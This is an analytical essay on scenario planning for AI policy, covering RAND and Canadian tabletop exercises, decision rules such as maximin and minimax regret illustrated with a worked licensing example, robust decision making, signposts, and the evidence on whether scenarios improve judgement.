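Smith and colleagues often state how many groups raised a point. These counts are useful, but they show how easily a need comes to mind, which may have little to do with how much it matters. All four groups wanted a back channel to China, but only one noticed that the agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications networks, although every group had recommended responses that needed large-scale coordination.

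It also matters who was playing:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

People with government experience filled 17 of the 50 places. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts, while in the fourth, all were current or former officials. The fourth run is probably the best guide to how a real committee would argue, but the findings combine all four runs.

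### The three reports of 2026

In 2026 RAND published three reports that each draw on many games:

| Subject | Games | Period | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic and social effects | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | Two scenarios: Economic Crisis, and Business and Civil Society |
| Collapse of legitimacy, economic stability or technical control | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | Five scenarios: Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, European Energy, Business and Civil Society, and one about the geopolitics of energy in Korea |
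| Europe | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Games held in Europe or with European scenarios |

For RAND's *Infinite Potential*, the report on economic and social effects, researchers ran games with players from the United States, Europe and Asia, including former officials, think-tank staff, specialists in AI policy, and leaders from business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining or unemployment insurance could respond. They worried that income tax revenue would shrink just as demand for public spending rose, and that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight. They also could not resolve whether to adopt AI faster, which might destabilise the country, or more slowly, which might let China get ahead.

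RAND recommends monitoring the labour market in real time and authorising emergency spending in advance, to start when job losses pass a threshold. It says governments should also learn to evaluate the leading AI systems without relying on the companies' own reports, and plan how to deal with dominant AI firms. It also proposes piloting shorter working weeks and universal basic income, and coordinating internationally on taxing AI.

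The games support some of these proposals better than others. If players try to send money to laid-off workers and find that they must first wait for a new law, that is a good reason to authorise the spending in advance. But a two-hour game cannot show whether a basic income would work. Lost tax revenue is also better estimated with an economic model, which could at least be checked against past recessions.

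RAND's five-scenario report extends the search for missing capabilities and plans to cyber and energy crises, and is intended for companies and civil society as well as governments. The European report covers what Europe in particular would need. RAND selected its games by place as well as by scenario, which makes sense because a list of powers that the US president lacks is of limited use to European officials.

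The three samples add up to 69 games, but some games probably appear in more than one report. The two reports with 26 games each both include the Business and Civil Society scenario, and their periods overlap. The five-scenario report must include at least one game on each of its other four scenarios, so it can share at most 22 games with the economic report. Together, these two reports cover at least 30 different games. The five-scenario report's European Energy scenario also seems to fit the European report, and all 17 European games could be among those 30. The total is therefore between 30 and 69. If two reports make the same recommendation, it may have come from the same game.

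### Games with competing teams

Players in Robot Insurgency are all on the same side, and the designers write both turns in advance. The agents spread in the second turn no matter what the players recommended in the first, so the game can't show whether a better first decision would have helped.

Four competing teams typically play Intelligence Rising, representing governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). A team that holds back a risky system may see a competitor release one. A game lasts four to five hours, or about three in an abbreviated version. Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, one of the game's creators, told Axios that attempts to make it shorter had failed. He and his colleagues also built an online version, but they find the board game's results more instructive.

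Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and gained firmer rules a year later. An outside specialist interviewed its three senior facilitators to draw lessons from 43 games. The facilitators had seen far more games than any player, so they could notice recurring strategies. But the lessons depend on what three people remember and find significant, and they may remember dramatic games better than dull ones.

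### The Canadian exercise

On 26 March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day exercise in Ottawa. The roughly 30 participants included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. The exercise was closer to a workshop than a game, as Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe it in *AI National Security Scenarios*. Participants received a background paper in advance, discussed the scenarios in groups and compared conclusions at the end.

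The organisers combined five rates of progress in AI, two levels of human control over it and three possibilities for the number of leading developers. From the resulting 30 combinations they chose five scenarios for 2030:

- In AI Stall, AI is barely more capable than in 2026, but it is more reliable and far more widely used.
- In Precarious Precipice, AI outperforms people at many computer tasks, and progress could level off or accelerate at any time.
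- In Hypercompetition, two or more companies or states each control a superintelligence.
- In Hyperpower, only one does.
- In Rogue ASI (artificial superintelligence), nobody controls it.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota deliberately favoured extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them. They call the assumption behind AI Stall "highly unrealistic" and consider human control of a superintelligence highly unlikely on such short timelines, so by their own account they do not expect three of the five scenarios. That is legitimate in a scenario set, but it affects how much one can conclude from the results. Their "overarching finding" is that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years, but the choice of scenarios had largely settled this before play began.

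The recommendations include limits on AI systems that could help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, arms-control agreements between the leading AI powers, and safeguards against one person or faction taking control of such systems. The most far-reaching is to prevent anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. The summary containing these proposals draws on background literature as well as the discussions, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 30 participants supported each one.

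The report separates "no regrets" policies, which help in most scenarios, from "necessary bets", which matter in one. It suggests that governments may need to implement both kinds as soon as possible. However, two of the bets conflict, so although a government can prepare for both, it can hardly carry them out at the same time. The bet for AI Stall is to speed up adoption by removing regulatory obstacles, while one bet for Precarious Precipice is an international limit on overall adoption, if needed.

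According to the discussion notes, participants who imagined an American company controlling the only superintelligence saw large risks but also possible benefits. Those who imagined China controlling it saw no benefits, and some called this "the worst thing that could possibly happen". The participants counted the United States as an ally of Canada. When asked what would happen if American politics changed the alliance, some said the pragmatic course was to hope to be on America's good side. This suggests that part of the group's reasoning depended on an alliance, and that these participants had no plan for losing it. It isn't evidence of what either country would do with a superintelligence.

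### What the record of a game can establish

A single player's move can reveal that the government may lack a legal power it needs. If someone in Robot Insurgency tries to have a manufacturer disable its robots and nobody at the table knows who may give the order, government lawyers can look it up the next day. They may find that the power exists and the players had forgotten it, which is also useful to know. The game can also reveal disagreements, such as two officials who would give civilians opposite instructions, so that they can resolve them before a crisis. These findings are useful regardless of how likely the attack is.

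Claims about how governments would behave need much more evidence. If all four groups chose to cooperate with China, the true share that would cooperate could still be as low as 47 per cent, because at that rate all four would cooperate about 5 per cent of the time (0.47⁴). If 26 out of 26 groups cooperated, the lower limit would be 89 per cent. Both figures assume that RAND drew the groups at random from everyone who might one day sit on such a committee, and no formula corrects for the way it actually chose them. RAND invited people for their work on AI or national security, on the recommendation of experts and other invitees, and scheduled them when at least ten were available on the same date. Players also know that nobody will die if they are wrong, and RAND told them that they did not have to act as a real officeholder would.

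A larger sample would not remove the designers' influence. RAND describes every Infinite Potential game as a future in which advances in AGI outpace governance, so players who conclude that the government's tools are too slow are partly repeating the premise. RAND's Rich Girven overstates what the games can show when he writes that they are testing whether society can keep control as AI shortens the time for feedback. If players decide to isolate a data centre, the designers have to decide whether that stops the agents, and nobody has observed a crisis like this that could inform their decision.

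War games can differ from real wars, even though their designers have more information than the designers of AGI games. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, RAND compared the war with the games about Russia it had run since 2014 and found striking similarities and differences. Russian forces performed relatively poorly in the real war. The designers of those games could study existing armies, weapons and terrain, whereas the designers of an AGI game have to invent the opponent.

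Some of these weaknesses can be reduced. Smith and colleagues suggest repeating Robot Insurgency with players who can quickly identify the attacker, to see how much that helps. For a fair comparison, the organisers would have to assign players to the two versions at random and change nothing else, whereas in the first four runs they adjusted the scenario and the options slightly as they went along. The ministry could run the same kind of comparison with its hospital game, giving half the groups the draft law and the other half a version that lets the agency withdraw a system after release. The ministry would learn whether officials use the new power and what they argue about when they do. It would still have to switch a system off to find out whether the hospitals could manage without it.

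## Choosing policies across several scenarios

In a stress test, one policy rarely does best in every scenario. More often, the ministry learns that one version of its law works well if AI progress stalls and badly if it speeds up, while another version does the reverse. The ministry then needs a decision rule, a procedure for picking one policy from the results. Several rules exist, and they can lead to different choices from the same results.

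### A worked example

Suppose the ministry has three options. Under strict licensing, nobody may release an advanced AI system without the agency's approval. With response capacity, developers may release what they like, but the agency has the staff, equipment and legal powers to contain a system that causes harm. Light regulation relies on existing law and voluntary reports from developers. Officials score each option from 0 (disastrous) to 10 (excellent) in four scenarios. These scores are imaginary and serve only to show how the rules work:

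| Policy | Stall | Steady | Rapid | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict licensing | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Response capacity | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Light regulation | 9 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

Light regulation scores 9 if AI progress stalls, because firms avoid paperwork for systems that never become very dangerous. It scores 0 if progress accelerates, because nobody can stop systems that become very dangerous.

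Let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the score of policy *a* in scenario *s*. Equal weighting means averaging each policy's scores over the *n* scenarios and choosing the highest average:

(1/*n*) Σₛ *u*(*a*, *s*)

Officials who have a view on the probabilities *pₛ* can use those as weights instead:

Σₛ *pₛ* *u*(*a*, *s*)

Suppose the stall and steady scenarios each get a weight of 40 per cent, the rapid scenario 15 per cent and the accelerating scenario 5 per cent. Light regulation then scores 0.40 × 9 + 0.40 × 8 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.05 × 0 = 7.25.

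Two other rules need no probabilities. Under maximin, officials find each policy's worst score and choose the policy whose worst score is highest:

maxₐ minₛ *u*(*a*, *s*)

Minimax regret compares policies with hindsight. The regret of a policy in a scenario is the gap between its score and the best score that any available policy gets there:

*r*(*a*, *s*) = max_b *u*(*b*, *s*) − *u*(*a*, *s*)

Officials then choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. If progress stalls, for example, the best available score is 9, so strict licensing has a regret of 9 − 2 = 7. The full set of regrets is:

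| Policy | Stall | Steady | Rapid | Accelerating | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict licensing | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Response capacity | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Light regulation | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

Between them, the four rules produce three different winners:

| Policy | Equal weights | Weights of 40, 40, 15 and 5% | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict licensing | 5.25 | 3.85 | 2 | 7 |
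| Response capacity | 5.00 | 4.75 | 4 | 5 |
| Light regulation | 5.00 | 7.25 | 0 | 8 |
| Winner | Strict licensing | Light regulation | Response capacity | Response capacity |

Equal weighting gives accelerating progress a 25 per cent chance, five times as much as the officials did, so it is less neutral than it may look. Maximin avoids probabilities, but it therefore counts an outcome fully however unlikely it is. It also does not always guard against the danger people have in mind. For response capacity, the worst case is a stall, in which the country has paid for a crisis team that has little to do.

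### How the choice of scenarios changes the winner

If a senior official finds the accelerating scenario far-fetched and deletes it, the largest regret of light regulation falls from 8 to 4, while response capacity stays at 5 and strict licensing at 7. Light regulation is now the best choice under minimax regret and under equal weighting, where it averages 6.67, and response capacity is still the best choice only under maximin.

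This change decides the matter under two of the rules, though the official may think of it as tidying up the scenario set before the real decision. Deleting the slow scenarios would have at least as much effect. Britain's health department left them out when it adapted the government's 2030 set. If the ministry did the same here, only the rapid and accelerating scenarios would remain, and strict licensing has the highest score in both. *Principles of Choice in Games Against Nature*, a university course page, describes the principle of dominance, which rules out a policy if another is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. With the slow scenarios gone, this principle would rule out the other two policies, and the ministry would no longer need a decision rule.

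Dividing a scenario can also change the result. Suppose the team splits the stall into one caused by technical limits and one caused by a fall in investment, and keeps the same scores for both. Equal weighting now counts a stall twice, although nothing about the world has changed. Light regulation's average rises to 5.8, ahead of response capacity at 4.8 and strict licensing at 4.6. Maximin and minimax regret give the same answers as before.

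Those two rules have weaknesses of their own. Under minimax regret, response capacity is the best choice when all three policies are available, but strict licensing becomes the best choice if the minister rules out light regulation. Light regulation did best in the slow scenarios, so regret there was measured against it. Without it, the largest regret is 2 for strict licensing and 3 for response capacity.

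A better rule would not remove every such problem. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a result by Gustafsson that no rule for choosing under ignorance can meet all of five conditions that each seem plausible. One condition is that the choice should not depend on how people divide up the possible states of the world. Gustafsson gives up that condition, and Schwarz agrees that this is not obviously terrible. For a ministry, this would mean accepting that the division into scenarios affects the choice, and defending that division as openly as the scores.

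The table may therefore be most useful for identifying what the choice depends on. Under minimax regret, the ministry's choice between response capacity and light regulation depends on whether it takes accelerating progress seriously. Officials can debate that directly, but doing so is harder if someone has removed the scenario before they see the table.

### Britain's pandemic plans

British pandemic planners relied mainly on one scenario, an influenza pandemic. Pandemic influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020 (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, 2026), but the preparations did not anticipate how people without symptoms would spread Covid-19.

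The chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) found serious errors by the state and serious flaws in its emergency systems. According to NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service trusts in England, the flaws the Inquiry found in risk assessment included relying too much on the influenza scenario and concentrating on coping with the effects of a disease rather than preventing its spread.

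The government did consider infection without symptoms. *COVID*, an article on the assumptions behind the plans, reports that the government's reasonable worst case in February 2020 had up to 80 per cent of the population infected and only half of those infected showing symptoms, so up to two in five people would have carried the virus without knowing it. By then, however, the country had already prepared its plans and equipment for influenza.

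More scenarios of the same kind would not have helped much, because five influenza outbreaks that differed only in the number of deaths would all have tested how well hospitals cope. The planners' table also lacked a row for stopping the spread, because they had no developed policy for doing so. Adding a scenario is of limited use if nobody then looks for new policies. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended moving away from single reasonable worst cases and assessing a wider range of scenarios.

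Mengesha and colleagues see a similar gap for AI. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years. The ministry's testing agency would take about four years to set up, so by the time the assessment covered the dangers the agency is meant to address, it would be too late to set the agency up in time.

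### Robust decision making

Four scenarios are few enough to discuss in a meeting, but they leave out most of what could happen. Robust decision making, a method from RAND, uses a computer to test a policy in hundreds or thousands of futures and look for the conditions under which the policy fails. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes this as running the usual analysis "backward". Analysts start with a plan and ask which futures would make it fail, instead of predicting the future and choosing the best plan for it.

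The method has four steps, which people repeat until they settle on a plan:

1. The people involved in the decision agree on their goals, the available options and the main uncertainties.
2. Analysts run a computer model of each option under many different sets of assumptions, and record how it performs.
3. They use statistics and charts to find the conditions that best separate the failures from the successes. These conditions become the scenarios.
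4. The participants weigh the options against each other and decide whether protection against those conditions is worth its cost. If they think of a better plan, they return to the beginning.

This method derives its scenarios from the stress test, whereas in the methods described earlier, analysts write scenarios first and then test the policy against them. The computer can also find a weakness in the policy under a combination of conditions that nobody had thought to write about.

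Lempert and colleagues illustrate the method with a water agency in Southern California, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency. Its 2005 plan depended on increasing groundwater use by 75 per cent and recycled water use by 600 per cent, and its planners had not considered climate change. RAND modelled the plan in 200 cases with different assumptions about climate, costs and the agency's ability to meet its targets. The agency counted a case as a failure if total costs, including the cost of shortages, were at least 20 per cent above its best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases.

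High costs came from three conditions occurring together: rainfall fell by at least 10 per cent, the share of rain reaching underground reserves fell by at least 3 per cent, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. None of these alone made the plan fail. Knowing this, the agency could discuss a specific danger instead of arguing about climate forecasts in general.

The 120 failures do not mean that the plan had a 60 per cent chance of failing, because RAND chose the range of assumptions, and a range with more dry futures would have produced more failures. Reading the count as a probability would treat all 200 cases as equally likely, just as equal weighting did with the four scenarios. The count is better evidence when analysts compare plans over the same cases, though the comparison still depends on which cases they included.

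The method can also show which assumption a dispute depends on. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew federal terrorism insurance. RAND varied 17 uncertain factors and found that two had the most effect on the cost to taxpayers: the likelihood of an attack causing over $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay for anyway. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay for none of these uninsured losses, and concluded that the programme would cost taxpayers money. Under almost any other assumption about Congress, the programme saved them money. Congress renewed it. Lempert and colleagues say their analysis contributed significantly to the debate, although they are judging their own work.

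Even without a computer model, the ministry can still ask what someone would have to believe to prefer one option to another. Suppose it groups the stall and steady scenarios as a slow future and the other two as a fast one, and treats the scenarios within each group as equally likely. Light regulation then has the highest expected score if the chance of a fast future is below about 48 per cent, and strict licensing has the highest if it is above that. Two officials who put the chance at 10 and 40 per cent do not need to resolve their disagreement, because they would choose the same policy, but two who put it at 40 and 60 per cent would choose different ones.

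Using the full method for AI policy is harder. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a LessWrong post, proposes generating thousands of AI scenarios and designing policies that do well in nearly all of them. RAND could model rainfall, reservoirs and pipes, whose behaviour engineers understand fairly well, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI companies, rival governments and AI systems would respond to a licensing law. If a model leaves out the possibility that developers move abroad, running the model ten thousand times will not reveal that possibility. The runs would still show what follows from the stated assumptions, which helps find contradictions in an argument but is a weaker test of a policy.

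### Adaptive plans and signposts

An adaptive plan combines immediate action with a list of signposts to watch for and changes to make if they appear. In the Californian case, this meant checking the gap between projected supply and demand every five years and acting if it exceeded a set threshold. With the same near-term investments, the adaptive version of the 2005 plan failed in about 30 cases instead of 120. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and the storage of water for dry years, and this version failed in 25 cases.

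Making every proposed improvement at the start, with no later updates, would have removed almost all of the weakness but would have been the hardest package to carry out. The agency preferred to do some of the work at once and the rest only if it proved necessary.

The ministry could do something similar by starting with light regulation but also passing a licensing law now and leaving its main powers dormant until signposts show that progress is speeding up. Suppose this plan scores 8, 7, 5 and 4 in the four scenarios. It would have the highest average under equal weighting, at 6, and the lowest maximum regret, at 4, and it would tie with response capacity under maximin. Even with the weights that favour slow progress, it would score 6.95, close to light regulation's 7.25.

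These imaginary scores are valid only if the warning comes in time. If progress accelerates and the agency reacts too late, the plan scores 1 instead of 4 in that scenario, its average drops to 5.25, and its largest regret rises to 7. A signpost therefore has to appear early enough for the government to finish the actions it triggers. If the ministry waits for the signpost before asking Parliament for a law and hiring staff, it needs about four years' warning. If the law has already passed and a core team is in place, it might need only months.

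RAND gives two signposts for revising plans that assume slow progress: AI completing software projects of several weeks, and AI automating more than half of AI research. The first is easier to observe, because an outside organisation can give an AI system a long software project and see whether it finishes. The share of AI research done by AI is mostly visible inside the companies, and Sarma and colleagues note that companies may not want to develop or share such measures on their own. A ministry needs a reporting duty for developers, or an agreement with them, before it can use this signpost.

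They also recommend different signposts for different policies. Security measures should respond to what AI systems have been shown to do, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern even before anyone sells it. Help for workers can respond to observed job losses and wages, if the government has already built the programmes to deliver it. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts, because starting and stopping it is expensive.

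Sarma and colleagues advise against using such indicators to trigger automatic responses. AI systems have already passed professional exams and exhausted benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, and none of these events alone changed policy dramatically. When a system crosses a threshold, people disagree about what that means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

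The same history could support the opposite advice. If governments did little as systems kept crossing remarkable thresholds, one reason may be that none had committed to act. Mengesha and colleagues point to the "if-then commitments" of AI developers, in which a dangerous ability triggers a specific safety measure. Governments could adopt the same principle, but the companies' thresholds differ and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a system has crossed one. A workable compromise would be for the ministry to commit in advance to a review with a deadline. For instance, if an AI system completed a three-week software project alone, ministers would have 60 days to either activate licensing or explain publicly why they had not.

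### A pilot for AI crises

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues piloted the use of capability-based planning to decide what a government should be able to do in an AI crisis. Defence and emergency planners already use this method, in which they consider a range of possible crises and work out which abilities those crises call for. Planners don't have to agree on how likely an AI system is to copy itself to rented computers before asking who would detect it and who could order the computers' owner to shut them down.

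They chose four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class they set three yes/no questions and looked for a scenario to fit each combination of answers, giving eight scenarios per class. The cyber scenarios, for example, differ in whether someone intends the harm, whether few or many people have access to the AI, and whether the AI acts without human approval. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, they chose the most severe.

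This procedure is meant to expose any bias in the selection. Mengesha and colleagues contrast it with an American set of 15 national planning scenarios. Twelve of those concerned terrorism, so the resulting list of capabilities leaned towards terrorism too.

They define a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. For each capability and scenario, a rater answers three yes/no questions, which they call gates:

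- Does the scenario create a need for the capability?
- Could a generally competent government use it in time without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it, because nothing could replace it?

If a scenario creates a need for a capability, raters score the capability's effectiveness and its harmful side effects on three-point scales. Otherwise, they leave those scores blank. The scales are coarse because a few raters can agree on a rough order more reliably than on fine distinctions.

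The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice. It then counted how often each one passed five different decision rules:

| Rule | When a capability counts | Result in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps at least partly, without severe side effects | Mobilising institutions and joint international action lead |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects | Containing AI systems in use leads |
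| Do-no-harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort | Mostly the no-regret order |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and has no substitute | Mostly the no-regret order |
| Worst-case | As for load-bearing, but only in existential scenarios | Low shares, since only seven scenarios are existential |

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if a larger study confirms this stability, a government could start with coordination before deciding how much risk to accept. Assigning a lead institution to each type of crisis would cost little. But some agreement between the rules was likely from the start, because they overlap. Four of the five count a capability that helps only partly. The fifth, decisive-only, does not, and it changes the order sharply. Under that rule, mobilising institutions counts in only 4 per cent of scenarios and containing AI systems in use counts in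 32 per cent.

The ratings also suggest where improvisation would fail. In loss-of-control scenarios, 62 per cent of the cases where a capability was needed required advance preparation, compared with 36 per cent for cyberattacks, where existing institutions can do more. Up to 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable in a single loss-of-control scenario. If that is right, a government with 11 of them might still fail, and spreading a budget thinly across all of them could waste the money.

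The team compared its crises with the five worlds of *AI Scenarios 2030* to see whether they fitted the British government's view of the future. Every crisis could occur in at least two of the worlds, though sometimes in a weaker form. Most fitted Take-Off better than Slow Burn, which was compatible with only about 14 per cent of them. The team's preference for severe scenarios may partly explain this.

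Mengesha and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the resulting demand for capabilities is "no-regret" under the government's declared uncertainty. If a crisis can occur in only two of five worlds, a capability built for it may be wasted in the other three, and also in those two if the crisis never happens. The comparison supports a weaker conclusion, that a department that takes the British scenarios seriously cannot dismiss these crises as irrelevant to it.

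They treat the specific rankings as tentative. Their own team assigned the ratings, and its effectiveness ratings for actions no state has taken are informed guesses. The paper's design implies 32 scenarios, but its full matrix has 28 and its comparison with the British worlds has 29. With 28 scenarios, a single rater would have to make 1,820 assessments, each involving up to five judgements, to cover all 65 capabilities. The method does not measure what any government can actually do, or show when to invest or how to divide a budget.

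### Are the payoffs just guesses?

A critic could object that the scores are meaningless even if the arithmetic is correct, because nobody knows whether strict licensing deserves a 7 or a 4 if progress is rapid. *AI under great uncertainty* (2021) describes a deeper problem with decisions about the public use of AI: the consequences, the options and even the limits of the problem may be unclear. In that case, the table is also missing rows and columns.

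As with probabilities, one reply is that officials who refuse to write down scores still rely on unwritten ones. A table lets a colleague ask why licensing gets a 2 in the stall scenario and check which guesses affect the choice of policy. Under equal weighting, light regulation would win if its score in the accelerating scenario rose from 0 to 2. Under minimax regret, that score would have to reach 4. The ministry should not announce that licensing is "best on average" if a two-point change in one cell reverses the result.

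Some rules also need less precise information than others. *Principles of Choice in Games Against Nature* notes that maximin depends only on the order of the payoffs. Squaring every score preserves that order but changes the gaps between scores. Response capacity still wins under maximin, but light regulation now wins under equal weighting and also under minimax regret, where its maximum regret is 64 against 65. Anyone who uses averages or regrets therefore claims to know how much better one outcome is than another, which is a much stronger claim than knowing only how the outcomes rank.

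Officials can also replace scores with conditions that a policy must meet. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) used this approach to test the public documents of five universities in Western Australia against 15 scenarios, giving 75 cases. To pass, a university's documents had to name someone with the authority to decide, give criteria, set out a procedure and protect the people affected. Doing well on one condition could not make up for failing another. Only 20 cases passed, 14 of them because a named authority could use its discretion within stated limits. When AI assisted a person, 16 of 25 cases passed. Four passed when a person delegated a task to AI, and none passed when AI acted on its own.

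The main weakness was that documents named a responsible role without explaining how that person should decide. A ministry could fix this without knowing how likely each scenario is. But setting the pass mark still requires judgement. Poudyal coded all the cases alone and made the rules deliberately strict, so a more lenient reader might pass more of them. The documents also do not show what staff would do in practice.

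Combining safety, cost and freedom in a single score also hides a choice about how to weigh them. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes robust decision making as analysis with several objectives as well as several scenarios. The ministry could keep a separate table for each objective and let ministers decide how much cost to accept for more safety. This would keep officials from settling a political question when they score policies, though it would not improve the guesses.

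### Can robust policies be too bland?

Response capacity ranks first under both maximin and minimax regret, although it is not the best policy in any of the four scenarios. If the scenario weights of 40, 40, 15 and 5 per cent are right, it scores 2.5 points lower on average than light regulation. Critics can fairly ask whether these robustness criteria favour policies that are merely tolerable in every scenario.

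Sarma and colleagues list investments that should pay off whenever AGI arrives, including technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and forums for international coordination. But they consider strict near-term safety requirements sensible only if AGI is coming soon, so a minister could adopt the whole list and still not know whether to require licences. The pilot has the same difficulty, because mobilising institutions helps in many crises but, by the decisive-only figures, would change the course of about one in 28.

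One reason to give up the 2.5 points is to protect against low scores. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the low scores represent. If a 0 means an expensive but temporary mistake, a government can reasonably choose by average score. If it means losing control of AI permanently, there may be no later successes to offset it. This reasoning can be abused, because a terrible enough possibility could justify almost any precaution. Sarma and colleagues warn that excessive precaution also does harm, for example through rules that only large companies can afford to follow and research that never happens.

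If the winning policy is bland, the ministry may also have considered too few policies. The dormant licensing law did better than response capacity on most of the rules because it allowed a strong measure in the futures that needed one. The pilot also suggests that the list of strong measures can be short. Four of its 13 capabilities were needed only in existential scenarios: the power to contain AI models, the computers they run on, systems already in use and the surrounding infrastructure. A government could decide on these four separately, without requiring them to be useful in every future.

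Robust strategies can also be controversial. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and keeping its long-term options open. They present this as a plan neither to win the race to advanced AI nor to slow it down, so officials committed to either goal would have to change their priorities to adopt it.

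## Does scenario work improve decisions?

By the time the ministry has written its scenarios, run a game and argued over a table of scores, it has spent months of staff time. People who recommend this work usually claim that it improves decisions, which can mean four different things:

- Scenarios widen people's view, so officials notice possibilities they would have missed.
- Scenarios reduce bias, such as excessive confidence in a forecast.
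- Scenarios change what people decide.
- The changed decisions lead to better outcomes.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. An official who realises for the first time that a supplier could refuse an inspection may still leave the draft law unchanged, or may rewrite it and make it worse.

### Do scenarios widen people's view?

Most people who use foresight think it improves decisions. The World Economic Forum (2025) reports a study in which 97 per cent of firms agreed that foresight supports organisational learning. But because nearly every firm agreed, the answers can't be used to distinguish firms whose foresight works from those whose foresight doesn't. Managers who paid for an exercise also have a reason to say they learned from it.

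An earlier article from the World Economic Forum (2023) describes research on organisations that planned together for the uncertainty of Brexit. Joint planning seemed to help people identify factors they would have missed if each organisation had done its own scenario planning. They also came to believe that together they could influence some things each organisation had thought beyond its control. The research compares joint scenario planning with separate scenario planning, so it gives the ministry a reason to invite hospital managers and AI developers to the same workshop, but the benefit may come from meeting other people rather than from the scenarios.

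### Do scenarios reduce bias?

In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) searched the literature and found only three experiments on whether scenarios influence managers' judgement. All three used students, and the two that measured confidence had opposite results.

In Paul Schoemaker's 1993 experiments, MBA students forecast quantities such as a company's profit margin and gave a range around each forecast. After working with scenarios they gave wider ranges, which suggests they had become less confident. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates for forecasts over five decades, on subjects such as the world's population and the murder rate in Chicago. Students who read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group that read none. Schoemaker's study had no control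 group, and his students knew more about what they were forecasting, so either difference might explain the conflicting results.

Neither change is good or bad in itself. Wider ranges would be an improvement if an official's "90 per cent" ranges contain the true value only 60 per cent of the time, but would only be less informative if the ranges already contain it 90 per cent of the time. Nobody can fully score Kuhn and Sniezek's forecasts until the 2040s, so it is too early to say whether the extra confidence was a mistake.

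In the third experiment, Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. The students also rated their decisions as better, but self-ratings are weaker evidence.

Schoemaker suggests that scenarios work by setting one bias against another. If people are too sure that the future will resemble the present, the persuasiveness of a few detailed stories about other futures may correct their view. But nothing in this mechanism prevents overcorrection.

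The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years scoring experts' political forecasts. According to Econlib (2006), his scenario exercises led people to raise their probabilities for events that then did not happen. "Foxes" who specialised in the topic were most prone to this error. Foxes, as Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) explains, have no grand theory and look for the right perspective on each problem. In Tetlock's earlier results they had forecast slightly better than chance, while "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, had done worse than chance. In the scenario exercises, the hedgehogs' habit of dismissing odd possibilities protected them from this error.

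This is awkward for a ministry, because open-minded specialists are the people it would most want on a scenario team. It can partly guard against the problem by always asking for all the probabilities together. Suppose an expert gives slow, steady and rapid AI progress chances of 20, 50 and 30 per cent. She then reads a vivid story about each and, taking them one at a time, raises her figures to 40, 55 and 45. These add up to 140 per cent, which is impossible for three mutually exclusive futures. Scaling them back to 100 gives about 29, 39 and 32, but these figures may still be less accurate than her original ones.

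Phadnis and colleagues studied how scenario work affects experienced people's judgments about real decisions. They ran workshops at three American transport agencies, where carriers' chief executives, government planners and other experts judged investments in ports, railways and roads over a 30-year horizon. A few days beforehand, each expert answered a questionnaire about the investments. The researchers then randomly assigned the experts to one of three or four scenarios, balancing the types of organisation in each group. Each group read a brochure, watched a fictional newscast from 2037 and evaluated the investments for its scenario. The groups then compared their results. The experts answered the same questionnaire again after working with one scenario and after seeing them all.

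| Workshop | What the experts judged | Pairs of answers | Before and after several scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington State's transport department | 16 investments | 343 | 55% of answers changed; answers with the highest confidence went from 158 to 157 |
| An ocean port | 15 investments | 285 | 69% of answers changed; average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4% |
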